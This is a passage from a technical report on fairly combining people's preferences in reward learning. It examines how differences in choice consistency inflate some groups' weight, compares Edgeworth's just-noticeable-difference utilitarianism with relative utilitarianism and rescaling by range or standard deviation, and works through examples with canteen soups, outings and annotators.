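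Davis and colleagues also divided the fishers into two groups by consistency. The more consistent group, 25% of the sample, had a scale for "most important" choices 58 times that of the rest. In a sum of fitted rewards, that group would hold 95% of the total weight. The exact figures are unreliable because the weight for one very unpopular reason was too extreme to estimate well from the data. Still, an analyst who used a standard method and ignored scale could let 13 of the 52 fishers determine nearly the whole decision.

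### Patients and caregivers

Health researchers use choice experiments to learn which treatments patients want, but only a few of their studies deal explicitly with differences in scale. *Preference heterogeneity in health valuation* (Karim, Craig and colleagues, 2023) looked for hidden groups of Peruvian respondents who differed in scale as well as taste when they compared states of health. *Understanding Preference Heterogeneity in Digital Neurorehabilitation* sorted 1,055 respondents into three groups by what they wanted from digital stroke rehabilitation, and modelled their consistency separately. *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (2019) found that choice experiments could predict real-world-like decisions if analysts allowed for differences in both scale and preferences. Numeracy, decision-making style and experience with the treatment also seemed to matter. Numeracy and experience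 plausibly make it easier to work out which option is better, so they would raise β in the rational-inattention model whether or not the person cares more.

*Taste or Scale?* (2026), published in *Medical Decision Making*, demonstrates how to compare two groups. The author simulated 500 patients and 500 caregivers, each making three choices between two cancer treatments and no treatment. Both groups had the same preference weights but different amounts of noise. As intended, Swait and Louviere's test showed a large difference in scale and no significant difference in tastes. The amounts the two groups would pay for each improvement didn't differ significantly either.

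These checks show that patients and caregivers make the same trade-offs, but not that both groups care equally. If patients had weighted every feature, including cost, more heavily by the same proportion, the test result would have been the same. The amounts people would pay would also have matched, because they are ratios of weights. The respondents were simulated, so the study provides no evidence on whether real patients choose more consistently than real caregivers.

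### Education, income, age and sex

The best-known evidence on who chooses consistently comes from *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), by Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman. They recruited 1,182 adults from a Dutch household panel. Each person divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, knowing that a coin toss would determine which account paid out. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each time.

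The researchers tested whether any stable utility function could explain all 25 of a person's decisions. If someone could have afforded division B when they chose A, and could have afforded more than A when they chose B, no sensible utility function fits both choices. The study's index measures how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove every such contradiction, including cycles of three or more choices. A perfectly consistent person scores 1. The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average.

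People with more education scored higher on average than people with less, and people with high incomes scored higher than people with low incomes. Younger people were more consistent than older people, and men were more consistent than women. Scores also varied widely within each group. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. Choi and colleagues interpret the index as a measure of how well people make decisions.

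The index measures consistency with utility maximisation, not β. Someone who splits every budget equally without thinking scores a perfect 1, even if the money means nothing to them. The index is still subject to the confound, since a person with noisy choices will contradict themselves more often when the stakes feel small. But the income result suggests that consistency doesn't depend only on how much people care about the payout. If it did, the rich should have scored lower, because an extra euro usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

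If the same pattern holds in the choices from which analysts infer rewards, an uncorrected sum would favour educated, well-off, younger and male respondents, as well as people who are good with numbers, know the subject and have time to read the options. How much this matters for a particular decision depends on how consistency covaries with preference, but these groups plausibly want different things on many questions, such as whether a city should spend money on a cycle path or a bus service. With a β ratio of 2.9, the ratio between the extremes in the genetic-testing survey, a minority of just over a quarter would outweigh a majority that cares just as much.

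### Predicting an annotator's β

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, build personal characteristics directly into reward learning. They assume that all annotators share one reward function but differ in rationality, which depends on characteristics *x* such as age and gender. In this report's notation, their assumption is

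$$\beta(x) = \psi_0(x) + \gamma \cdot \psi(x)$$

where the analyst chooses the functions $\psi_0$ and ψ in advance and estimates the weights γ from the comparisons. The algorithm alternates between improving the reward function and improving γ.

The term $\psi_0$ fixes the scale. Without it, doubling γ and halving all the rewards would leave every choice probability unchanged. Suppose instead that the analyst uses years of education and sets

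$$\beta = 1 + \gamma \times (\text{years} - 12)$$

An annotator with 12 years of education now has a β of 1, so their log-odds equal the reward differences. If annotators with 16 years have log-odds twice as large, γ must be 0.25 and their β is 2. The 1 is a convention. If the analyst had used 2 instead, all the rewards would be half as large and the model would fit just as well. The known term must also be something the unknown terms can't reproduce. If the analyst added an unknown constant to the formula, it could offset the 1, and the scale would be undetermined again.

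As with Fay and Gus, the estimate that one group has twice the β depends on assuming that both groups share the same reward. The more educated annotators may instead care twice as much about answer quality.

Differences in taste can again make people look like adversaries, and the analyst's choice of reference group determines which people. If annotators with 12 years of education prefer plain answers and those with 16 years prefer technical ones just as strongly, the best fit with 12 years as the reference point is γ = −0.5, which gives the more educated group a β of −1. Liu, Lu and Sun interpret a β of zero or below as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. If the reference point were 16 years, the less educated annotators would get that label instead.

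In the paper's simulations, 95% confidence intervals for the parameters contained the true values about 95% of the time, with as few as 200 comparisons. But the simulated annotators all shared one reward function. The paper motivates its method with PRISM, a data set of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries who differ in religion, education and employment. Those characteristics may well predict how carefully people answer, but they also predict what people want.

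## The case for counting consistent choosers more

Some economists would defend the extra weight that consistent choosers get, which so far has looked like an accident of estimation. In their view, the smallest difference a person can reliably notice is a natural unit of well-being, so someone who notices finer differences has more units at stake.

### Edgeworth's unit of pleasure

The idea comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. In 1834 Ernst Weber proposed that the smallest increase in a weight that people can detect is proportional to the starting weight. The economist Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), proposed a similar unit for happiness, the just-perceivable increment of pleasure. He counted every increment equally, whoever felt it. By this count, if a concert lifts Ana six increments above neutral and Ben three, a concert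 for Ana is worth as much as concerts for two people like Ben.

Edgeworth called the equality of just-perceivable increments of pleasure "a first principle incapable of proof", but he offered an argument for it. If someone prefers one such increment to another, the preferred one must be more pleasurable. It must then contain at least two perceivable increments, so it was not just-perceivable.

This argument works best for a single mind, which can compare both increments. Nobody can feel one of Ana's increments and one of Ben's and report which was larger. Edgeworth simply extended the axiom to everyone, but he had a good reply to economists who refused to do the same. They were willing to add up one person's pleasures at different times, and he argued that this raised the same sort of difficulty and rested on an equally unprovable axiom.

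### From pleasure to choice

In 1952 the statistician Leo Goodman and the economist Harry Markowitz applied the idea to choices. They assumed that each person sorts options into a finite number of levels and can't choose between options on the same level. If society treats everyone alike and considers only how many levels each person moves up or down, it must rank options by adding up the levels. For example, if the library is two levels above the park for Carla, and the park is one level above the library for Dev and for Emma, the two places tie.

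The economist Yew-Kwang Ng wanted to derive the equality of these units from a weaker assumption, so in 1975 he proposed an axiom about majorities. Roughly, if at least half the population prefers one option and nobody prefers the other, the first option is better for society. People who can't tell the options apart count as having no preference.

Four people are enough to see how the proof works. Let 1 be the largest change in utility that a person fails to notice:

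| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

If Ana and Ben gained slightly more than 1 in the first change, they would notice. Carla and Dev still wouldn't notice their losses, so by the axiom social welfare would rise. If Carla and Dev lost slightly more than 1 instead, welfare would fall. The change in the table lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, so if welfare varies smoothly, it stays the same. The second change leaves welfare the same for the same reason.

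Together, the changes take two units from Dev and give two to Ana without affecting welfare. We could repeat this for any pair of people from any starting point, so society must add up utilities measured in these units.

### Argenziano and Gilboa's theorem

Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Perception-theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule from an axiom about one person at a time. They give each person a detection threshold. Person *i* strictly prefers *x* to *y* if and only if

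$$u_i(x) - u_i(y) > \delta_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the person's just-noticeable difference, or JND, on their own utility scale. With such a threshold, a person can be indifferent between neighbouring options but not between distant ones. In an example from R. Duncan Luce, nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, but enough extra grains make a difference that most people care about.

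The threshold also makes utility measurable. Any two utility functions that describe the same preferences with the same δ must give the same number of whole JNDs between two options. If we double both a person's utilities and their threshold, we still describe the same person, so we can set every threshold to 1 and count utility in JNDs. This is why Argenziano and Gilboa think choice data alone can make comparisons between people meaningful.

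They then assume that society has its own threshold, $\delta_0$, and add an axiom called Consistency. If only person *i*'s share of goods changes, society prefers the change if and only if *i* does. The "if" half is hard to reject, since *i* prefers the change and nobody else is affected. The "only if" half requires society to be no more sensitive than the person concerned. If Ana can't tell two shares apart, the difference doesn't matter to society either.

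From this axiom and some technical conditions, such as continuity, they prove that social welfare takes the form

$$u_0 = c + \sum_i \frac{\delta_0}{\delta_i}\, u_i$$

across any set of allocations that differ by whole numbers of JNDs for each person. Here *c* is a constant.

To see why, suppose we measure welfare in units where society's threshold is 1. Ana notices a change in her utility only if it exceeds one JND. If her utility rises by exactly one JND, she doesn't notice, so welfare can rise by at most 1. If it rises by slightly more than one JND, she notices, so society has to prefer the change, and welfare must rise by more than 1. Because welfare is continuous, a gain of exactly one JND for Ana must raise it by exactly 1.

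The same reasoning applies to Ben, whatever Ana has. If she gains three JNDs and he loses two, welfare rises by one. Argenziano and Gilboa therefore don't have to assume that society adds utilities. Without the "only if" half of the axiom, however, society could count each of Ben's JNDs twice, or combine utilities in some other way.

The two economists describe their weights inconsistently. They call the weights the inverse of people's JNDs in the abstract of an earlier version, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016), but proportional to JNDs in the abstracts of *Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2017) and the published article.

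The theorem gives the weight as $\delta_0/\delta_i$, so a person's weight is inversely proportional to their threshold, and Ng reads the published result the same way. Proportional weights can't be right in this model, because doubling both a person's utilities and their threshold describes the same person, but with proportional weights it would quadruple their contribution to the total.

### The sum of fitted rewards as Edgeworth's rule

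Psychologists usually define the JND as the difference that people detect 75% of the time. In the Boltzmann-rational model, choosing the better option 75% of the time means odds of 3 to 1, so β times the reward difference equals ln 3. The JND is therefore

$$\delta_i = \frac{\ln 3}{\beta_i} \approx \frac{1.10}{\beta_i}$$

A person with a β of 1 has a JND of 1.10 units of reward, and a person with a β of 2 has a JND of 0.55. If we weight each person's reward by the inverse of their JND, the total is

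$$\sum_i \frac{R_i}{\delta_i} = \frac{1}{\ln 3} \sum_i \beta_i R_i$$

This is the sum of fitted rewards, divided by a constant that is the same for everyone. If we defined the JND by 90% detection, ln 9 would replace ln 3, but the ranking of options wouldn't change. The apparent error in separate fitting is therefore Edgeworth's rule. It gives the same comparisons as ρ = 1, where the analyst attributes all differences in consistency to how much people care.

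In the Saturday outing example, Carla's fitted difference of 2.94 equals 2.68 JNDs in favour of the library, and her friends' differences equal 1.26 JNDs each in favour of the park. On Edgeworth's view, the assistant was right to pick the library, by a margin of 0.16 JNDs. On Argenziano and Gilboa's view, however, the two options would tie, because society prefers an option only if it raises welfare by more than one JND.

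Their theorem doesn't even determine the sign of such a small margin. It covers whole JNDs, and between them it requires only that welfare rise with each person's utility. Carla gains between two and three JNDs from the library, and each friend loses between one and two, so the change in welfare could be anywhere from −2 to +1. Argenziano and Gilboa suggest narrowing the gaps by applying the axiom at every detection probability above 50% and adding assumptions that link the resulting scales.

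This works in the Boltzmann-rational model because changing the detection probability multiplies everyone's JND by the same factor. It fails when people's noise has different shapes, because their relative weights then depend on which detection probability defines the JND, and that is a laboratory convention. Suppose Dev had the same rewards and β as Emma, but picked at random on one Saturday in five. His weight relative to hers would be 79% if we defined the JND by 60% detection and 75% if we used the usual definition. It would be zero at 90% detection, because no reward difference would be large enough to make him choose that consistently.

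### Where the rule gives the right answer

Argenziano and Gilboa support the rule with everyday moral judgements. In their example, Frank and Ted work in the same university department and both want its only reserved parking space. Frank uses a wheelchair, and Ted can walk. Ted might climb three steps without noticing them, while Frank has to find a way around or ask for help. The steps make a difference of more just-noticeable differences (JNDs) for Frank than for Ted, so under the rule Frank should get the space, and most people would agree.

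They explain progressive taxation in the same way. A starving person notices the first dollar, which buys a loaf of bread, but someone who already spends $500 a day probably wouldn't notice an extra one. A given tax therefore takes fewer JNDs from a rich person than from a poor one, and we don't need a separate moral premise to conclude that the rich can more easily afford it.

These examples appeal to us because we assume that people differ in how much the outcome matters to them, not in how carefully they choose. Suppose Frank and Ted choose between parking spaces at different distances from the department. We can work out how large a difference in distance each of them needs in order to pick the nearer space 75% of the time:

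| Person | Cost of walking or wheeling 100 metres | β | JND in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 3 | 1 | 37 metres |
| Ted | 1 | 1 | 110 metres |
| Ted, if he chooses more consistently | 1 | 3 | 37 metres |

In the first two rows, the rule correctly infers that distance matters three times as much to Frank. In the third, Ted notices the same differences as Frank, so the rule treats their claims to the space as equal, even though the journey is still three times as hard for Frank.

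The tax example has the same weakness. Richer people chose more consistently in the Dutch budget experiment. If a rich person's β is twice a poor person's, an extra $100 has to matter more than twice as much to the poor person before giving it to them produces the larger sum.

### Trained palates and better information

Edgeworth's rule has some unattractive consequences because people can learn to notice finer differences. Argenziano and Gilboa describe a connoisseur and a layperson who have to share two bottles of wine, one excellent and one ordinary. The connoisseur can detect many differences between the wines and the layperson can't, so the rule gives the connoisseur the excellent bottle. This seems unfair, especially if the connoisseur learnt to appreciate good wine by being rich enough to drink it.

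Argenziano and Gilboa reply that we should look beyond a single evening. In their model, drinking good wine refines a person's taste, so a bottle given to the layperson now will produce more JNDs later. A person with sensitivity *A* gets $A\ln(1 + w)$ JNDs from a quantity *w* of good wine.

For example, suppose the connoisseur has a fixed sensitivity of 3, while the layperson starts at 1 and can approach 4 with practice. If there is only one period, with two bottles of good wine, the connoisseur should get both. If there are two periods, with two bottles in each, the total is highest when the layperson gets about 0.8 of a bottle in the first period and 0.9 in the second.

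The reply helps only people who can learn, because a layperson whose sensitivity stayed at 1 would still get no good wine in either period. The reply also assumes that people with trained palates enjoy wine more, but training may only have taught the connoisseur to tell bottles apart.

Edgeworth considered a related objection from William Thompson, an earlier writer on the distribution of wealth, that differences in people's capacity for happiness are artificial because they come from education. He answered that hardly anyone would still believe this, given what was known about heredity. But even someone who inherits a better ability to tell wines apart may not enjoy them more.

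Ng's distinction between two kinds of JND offers a better defence. A JND can be a difference in goods, such as grams of sugar, or in preference or utility. Edgeworth defined his increment as a difference in felt pleasure, which doesn't exactly fit either category. Training may let the connoisseur notice smaller differences between wines without adding any increments of pleasure. If so, Edgeworth's principle gives the connoisseur no extra weight.

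Unfortunately, the assistant can't apply this defence using choice data alone. Suppose Dev gets an app that shows how crowded the park and the library are, and with its help he picks his preferred place 95% of the time instead of 80%. His fitted reward more than doubles, though an afternoon in the park may be no more pleasant than before. To apply Edgeworth's principle, the assistant would have to know how many increments of pleasure each place gives Dev, and his choices don't reveal that.

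Ng accepts that market data are usually too coarse for applying the rule to real policies and that experiments may be necessary. Where people's preferences and happiness diverge, he would ultimately go by happiness.

Information can also change which differences a person notices. Argenziano and Gilboa grant that someone who wants as little sugar as possible isn't truly indifferent between two amounts she can't tell apart, because a kitchen scale would reveal her preference. They take no position on what "true indifference" is.

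The question matters more for a harmful substance. Nobody can taste a little lead in drinking water. If Ana has no other information, she will choose at random between a safe glass and a contaminated one, so under the "only if" half of Consistency the difference doesn't matter to society. An advocate can reply that we should use the choices she would make if the glasses were labelled, but a label would make her far more sensitive to lead without changing what lead does to her.

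### Who would lose weight

Evidence suggests that many older and less educated people choose less consistently, as do people who are tired when they answer. Counting just-noticeable differences (JNDs) measured from choices would therefore give these people less weight.

Tiredness is the easiest case to handle, because the analyst can measure people's choices when they are rested or average over several occasions. Lasting differences are harder, and advocates have dealt with them in two opposite ways.

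Edgeworth accepted unequal treatment. In *The Hedonical Calculus*, an 1879 article that he reprinted in his book, he defined a person's capacity for happiness by how much pleasure they get from a given amount of means. He compared distributing wealth to distributing fuel among engines of different efficiency. In the book, he concluded that "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means and more pleasure". He made an exception for famine, when even people of unequal capacity should get equal shares.

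Edgeworth also derived a rule under which people below a certain capacity for pleasure would have no children, although he warned that such abstract rules would need modifying in practice. These conclusions relied on further assumptions, particularly that capacity for pleasure rises with what he called evolution. A modern advocate can reject those assumptions, but Edgeworth saw that counting units of pleasure equally does not mean treating people equally.

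Argenziano and Gilboa expect the rule to help the vulnerable. In one example, an old man carries a heavy bag beside an athletic youngster. They argue that carrying the bag makes the old man worse off by many JNDs but would make the youngster worse off by very few. They suggest that a government could base people's weights on health and age, as proxies for their true JNDs.

This is a reasonable response to frailty, but an analyst who adds fitted rewards doesn't do it. The old man may intensely dislike carrying the bag and still give erratic answers to a survey about bags. His measured JNDs would then be larger than the government would assume from his age.

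Argenziano and Gilboa also argue that people would find it hard to cheat, because nobody can fake the ability to notice small differences. That is true of two unlabelled glasses of wine, but not of a questionnaire whose options are easy to tell apart. An annotator who always chose the shorter answer would look perfectly consistent, and so would be given more weight, whether or not they cared about length.

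### Is one person's step worth the same as another's?

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen objected to the approach's moral assumption that moving up one level of discrimination is equally important for everyone. Sen pointed out that a person may make few distinctions but feel strongly about each of them. Suppose Ben sorts lunches into only "good" and "bad", while Ana sorts them into ten grades. Going from the worst grade to the best takes Ana nine steps and Ben one, but that doesn't mean the improvement is worth nine times as much to Ana.

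The best response to Arrow and Sen is that equality between steps follows from axioms that look reasonable even to someone who hasn't considered adding up utilities. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which axiom is wrong.

Sen could answer that both axioms already contain the assumption. If Carla and Dev have coarse thresholds, they may suffer large losses in well-being without noticing them, and under Ng's majority axiom those losses can't outweigh small gains that Ana and Ben do notice. In Argenziano and Gilboa's proof, society has the same threshold for changes to Ana's share as for changes to Ben's. If Ana's smallest noticeable gain were worth much less than Ben's, society would have reason to respond to his gains sooner. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that their axiom implicitly compares people's JNDs.

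The advocates also disagree about which axiom is easier to accept. Argenziano and Gilboa object that Ng's axiom involves counting people, which feels close to assuming addition, and that it allows society to take a cent from someone who won't notice and give it to someone who will. To them, this resembles deception. Their own axiom avoids it by changing only one person's share at a time.

In a 2024 comparison of the two results, Ng replies that both lead to the same conclusion about the transfer. With two people, their formula also favors it once we count the JNDs, if the transfer has no hidden costs. The scheme they find most troubling, in which everyone gives a cent to one person, doesn't satisfy his axiom, which requires at least half the population to gain noticeably.

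He concludes that the two results are equivalent. He measures each person's utility in JNDs from the start and calls the rule unweighted utilitarianism. Argenziano and Gilboa keep the original utility scales, divide each person's utility by that person's JND, and call the rule weighted utilitarianism.

Ng also identifies a limit on their claim that choice data suffice. Consistency is convincing only if each person cares solely about their own private goods, and nothing else that matters to people changes. A group outing violates this condition. We can't send Carla to the library while holding her friends' afternoons fixed, because all three go to the same place. A language model with a single style for all its users also violates it.

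Ng would repair the axiom by holding other people's utility levels fixed instead of their goods. The proof would still work, but consumer choices alone would no longer be enough to apply the result. Analysts would need experiments and indirect comparisons, such as asking how much each friend would give up, in goods only they consume, to choose the destination.

### The account of noise that the argument needs

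The weights are right only if choice noise comes from a limit on how finely people feel differences in their own well-being, and the smallest difference they can feel is the same for everyone. In that case, a person who cares twice as much about soup gets twice as many noticeable steps of well-being from it, so their fitted reward is correctly twice as large.

Misjudgement, carelessness and unrecorded influences don't meet this requirement, because they make Ben's JND depend on his palate, his attention or how much he values company. Rational inattention does give the right weights if everyone has the same information cost, though the reason isn't that people feel equally large steps.

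Even an advocate who could rule out every other cause of noise would have to show that the smallest noticeable step is worth the same amount of well-being to each person. If each of Ben's steps is worth twice as much as each of Ana's, and both gain three steps from their favourite soup, they would choose equally consistently and get equal weight, although Ben has twice as much at stake.

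## Removing the noise factor by rescaling each person's reward

An analyst who doesn't want consistent choosers to count for more can cancel β without measuring it. Because β multiplies all of a person's rewards alike, it multiplies their spread by the same amount. Dividing a fitted reward by its own range, the gap between the best and worst options, therefore removes β:

$$\frac{\beta R}{\max(\beta R) - \min(\beta R)} = \frac{R}{\max R - \min R}$$

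The standard deviation works equally well, and so does the length of the vector if the reward is a weighted sum of features. Here are three people's rewards for the same three films, with the worst film set to 0:

| Person | True rewards | β | Fitted rewards | Divided by range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 0, 1, 4 | 1 | 0, 1, 4 | 0, 0.25, 1 |
| Jon | 0, 1, 4 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 2 | 0, 0.25, 1 |
| Kay | 0, 0.5, 2 | 1 | 0, 0.5, 2 | 0, 0.25, 1 |

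Rescaling removes the difference between Hana's and Jon's fitted rewards, which is correct because they care equally. But it also removes the difference between Hana's and Kay's, even though Hana cares twice as much as Kay. No method that uses only the fitted rewards could treat Jon and Kay differently, because their fitted rewards are identical. Rescaling is the case ρ = 0, in which the analyst attributes none of a person's consistency to how much they care.

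With only two options, everyone's rescaled difference is 1 in one direction or the other. Carla's vote for the library therefore loses to her friends' two votes for the park, whatever anyone's β is. This is majority voting, which the utilitarian rule was supposed to improve on.

### Relative utilitarianism

Adding up people's rewards after rescaling each person's to run from 0 to 1 is known in economics as relative utilitarianism. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a few reasonable conditions without making someone a dictator, and Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the rule by weakening those conditions. One of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. It shares its name with the condition on choice probabilities but is a different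 requirement. Dhillon and Mertens mainly dropped the part that forbids society to respond to the intensity of preferences, and proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened conditions.

In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2023) start from Harsanyi's conditions instead and use gambles to measure strength of preference. If Hana's rewards of 0, 0.25 and 1 also describe how she ranks gambles, she is indifferent between the middle film and a gamble with a 25% chance of the best film and a 75% chance of the worst. Moving from the worst film to the middle one is then worth as much to her as a 25-percentage-point increase in her chance of getting the best film rather than the worst.

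Their additional axiom applies when two people disagree about a pair of options and everyone else is indifferent. If the two preferences are equally strong on this measure, society must be indifferent too. Harsanyi's theorem already implies that society maximises a weighted sum of utilities, so if Hana gains 0.25 from a change, Kay loses 0.25 and society is indifferent, their weights must be equal.

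The axiom's fairness depends on how strength is measured. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that people's preferences don't require this measure, and they find it implausible that everyone is equally sensitive. They make a normative judgement that such differences shouldn't matter. In a later version of the paper, they add that people differ in their capacity for well-being and that the approach gives those differences no significance. Edgeworth's rule, by contrast, gives more to people with greater capacity.

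*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) distinguishes three reasons for rescaling. Someone might believe that people's true ranges are equal. They might accept that the ranges differ but think it unfair for a person with extremely strong preferences to dominate. Or they might think there is no fact about whose range is larger, and want an equitable agreement anyway. Evidence that Hana cares more than Kay would refute the belief in equal ranges but wouldn't affect the argument from fairness. But rescaling for fairness means abandoning the original aim of counting how much people care.

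### Range or standard deviation

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare ways of rescaling by whether they give everyone "equal say". They write mainly about a person weighing moral theories without knowing which is correct, but they believe their arguments also apply to comparisons between people. They consider the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory. Equal say is easier to defend when weighing people's interests, because that objection doesn't apply.

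One rejected proposal comes from Amartya Sen, who mentioned it to show that there are alternatives to the 0-to-1 scale. It sets each person's worst option to 0 and makes their utilities add up to 1. Suppose a canteen has ten soups. One customer loves one soup and is indifferent among the other nine, while another hates one soup and is indifferent among the rest. Under Sen's scale, the soup lover's one strong preference has a size of 1, while the soup hater's has a size of only 1/9. Rescaling by range or standard deviation would give both preferences the same size.

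Range has a different weakness, because it depends only on the two most extreme options. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, Sophie has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad things can be, with a lower limit of ten billion lives of agony. Range rescaling makes a single lie as bad on the absolutist theory as those ten billion lives are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie mustn't lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

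The same thing can happen in a canteen. Suppose a vegetarian gives five meat-free soups a reward of 1 and five meat soups a reward of 0. Another customer gives one soup 1, one soup 0, four soups 0.6 and four soups 0.4. On most days the canteen is choosing between ordinary soups, so this customer has only 0.2 at stake:

| Divide by | Vegetarian's difference | Other customer's usual difference | Ratio |
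|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.83 | 2.4 |

If the disputed soup contains meat, outweighing the vegetarian takes six customers of the second kind under range rescaling, but only three under standard-deviation rescaling.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour equalising the variance by dividing each person's rewards by their standard deviation. In one argument, they treat each person's rewards as a point in space, with one coordinate per option. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence, so they measure a person's influence by the distance from that person's point to the nearest point of complete indifference. With straight-line distance, this equals the standard deviation times the square root of the number of options. Their proof leaves out the square root, which doesn't matter because the factor is the same for everyone. Other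 distance measures lead to dividing by the range or by the average distance from the median instead.

They also ask how much a person would expect to gain from slightly more weight in the sum, when we know nothing about what others want. If the person sees a larger difference between two options, the extra weight is more likely to change which one is chosen, and the person gains more if it does. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of the difference, and its average over all pairs of options is proportional to the variance of the person's rewards. If we counted only the chance of changing the result, we would equalise people's average differences instead of their variances.

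These arguments depend on a choice of distance or a definition of influence, so they don't settle the matter. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online essay by a collaborator on the project, is more tentative than the published article. It says the search for a principled method failed "in a certain sense", because no method clearly stood out. It also notes that people can sometimes gain by lying under any method of this kind that doesn't make someone a dictator. Under range rescaling, for example, a person who likes two films almost equally can help their favourite by pretending to hate the other.

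Vector length also depends on the units of the features. Suppose one annotator cares only about an answer's length and another only about its accuracy. If the analyst switches to units of answer length that are ten times as large, the first annotator's weight per unit becomes ten times as large, and dividing by vector length cancels the increase. A given difference in answer length then counts for a tenth as much as before. The analyst can avoid this by first giving every feature the same standard deviation. If the features are also uncorrelated, vector length is proportional to the standard deviation of the person's reward across answers.

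### Which options are on the list

Karni and Weymark acknowledge that adding an option can reverse society's ranking of two others. We can see this with Ana and Ben. Ana's fitted rewards for leek, tomato and lentil are 0, 1.39 and 4.33. Suppose Ben's are 0, 2.77 and 1.39, and the canteen then adds a pumpkin soup that Ana loves and Ben likes no more than leek. Her fitted reward for it is 8.66 and his is 0:

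| Soup | Rescaled total before | Rescaled total after |
|---|---|---|
| Lentil | 1.00 + 0.50 = 1.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 |
| Tomato | 0.32 + 1.00 = 1.32 | 0.16 + 1.00 = 1.16 |
| Leek | 0 | 0 |
| Pumpkin | not available | 1.00 + 0 = 1.00 |

The winner changes from lentil to tomato, although neither customer has changed their mind about either soup. Adding pumpkin doubled the range of Ana's rewards, so rescaling halved the weight of her preference for lentil.

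Dhillon and Mertens argue that some dependence on other options is unavoidable. To say that Ana prefers lentil to tomato more strongly than Ben prefers tomato to lentil, using only their preferences, we have to compare those soups with something else. Even so, whoever writes the menu can influence the result. Standard deviation also depends on how many options of each kind are listed. If nine of the ten soups contained meat, the vegetarian's difference would rise from 2 to 3.3 standard deviations. The range wouldn't change, because the best and worst rewards would stay the same.

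The analyst must also decide whether to rescale rewards within each decision or across many. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these approaches narrow and broad, and show that narrow rescaling can produce cyclic group preferences. Suppose three people rank three films from best to worst as C, B, A; A, C, B; and B, A, C. When only two films are available, narrow rescaling amounts to a majority vote, so B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

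Narrow rescaling also makes every decision equally important to everybody. Broad rescaling divides by a person's average spread over all the decisions they might face, which lets them have more at stake in some decisions than in others. For example, suppose the assistant chooses dinners for Carla, Dev and Emma as well as Saturday outings, and each kind of decision comes up equally often:

| Person | Fitted difference, outing | Fitted difference, dinner | Average range | Rescaled difference, outing |
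|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 2.94 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 1.5 for the library |
| Dev | 1.39 | 4.17 | 2.78 | 0.5 for the park |
| Emma | 1.39 | 4.17 | 2.78 | 0.5 for the park |

The library now wins by 0.5, because Carla appears to care more about outings than dinners and her friends appear to care more about dinners.

However, broad rescaling cancels β only if each person's β is the same for every kind of decision. Dev and Emma might choose dinners with three times the β they have for outings because menus are easier to judge. Dinners and outings would then matter equally to them, their preferences for the park should each count for 1, and the park should win by 0.5. Narrow rescaling avoids this assumption but ignores the stakes.

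### Errors in small samples

Rescaling cancels β exactly only if the fitted rewards are exact. If someone is truly indifferent, their rewards have a range of zero, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave those rewards unscaled, so they have no influence. But a person who clicks at random usually appears to have a preference in a small sample. After ten random choices between two options, one option is ahead 75% of the time, and rescaling then gives that option a full vote.

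The same kind of error also reduces the influence of people with real but noisy preferences. Suppose Dev and Emma each choose the park 60% of the time, and the assistant sees ten choices from each. Each of their records has a 63% chance of favouring the park, a 17% chance of favouring the library and a 20% chance of being tied. Carla's record almost certainly favours the library. With unlimited data, the park would always win by two votes to one, but with ten choices each, it wins only 40% of the time, the library wins 35% of the time, and the rest are ties.

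With more features, estimation error inflates the spread that the analyst divides by. Suppose a reward has six feature weights, each estimated with an independent standard error of 0.5. On average, the errors add 6 × 0.25 = 1.5 to the squared length of the fitted vector:

| Length with unlimited data | Expected squared length | Part due to error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 + 1.5 = 10.5 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75 | 86% |

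Rescaling gives both people's fitted vectors a length of 1, but most of the noisier person's vector is error. These errors point in random directions, so they tend to cancel when the analyst adds up many people's vectors, which leaves the noisy person's preferences with less weight. On average, the consistent person's preferences still have about 2.5 times the influence of the noisy person's, down from six times before rescaling.

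The analyst could ask noisy choosers more questions, or shrink the most uncertain rewards towards zero after rescaling. Shrinking reduces the effect of random clicks on the total, but it also gives inconsistent people less influence again.

Very consistent people cause a different problem. If Hana always picks her favourite film over the other two, her fitted range is infinite, and dividing by it reduces the difference between the other films to zero. A correction keeps the range finite, but the rescaled value of the middle film then depends on the size of the correction and the number of choices.

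### Combining rankings instead of rewards

Another way to remove β is to keep only the order of each person's options. WeBuildAI, the food-donation project that Feffer and colleagues describe and that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, does this with a Borda count. Pooled fitting also produces a Borda count, but from how often people choose each option, which depends on β. WeBuildAI uses the complete ranking from each stakeholder's model, so a stakeholder whose choices were noisy awards as many points as anyone else.

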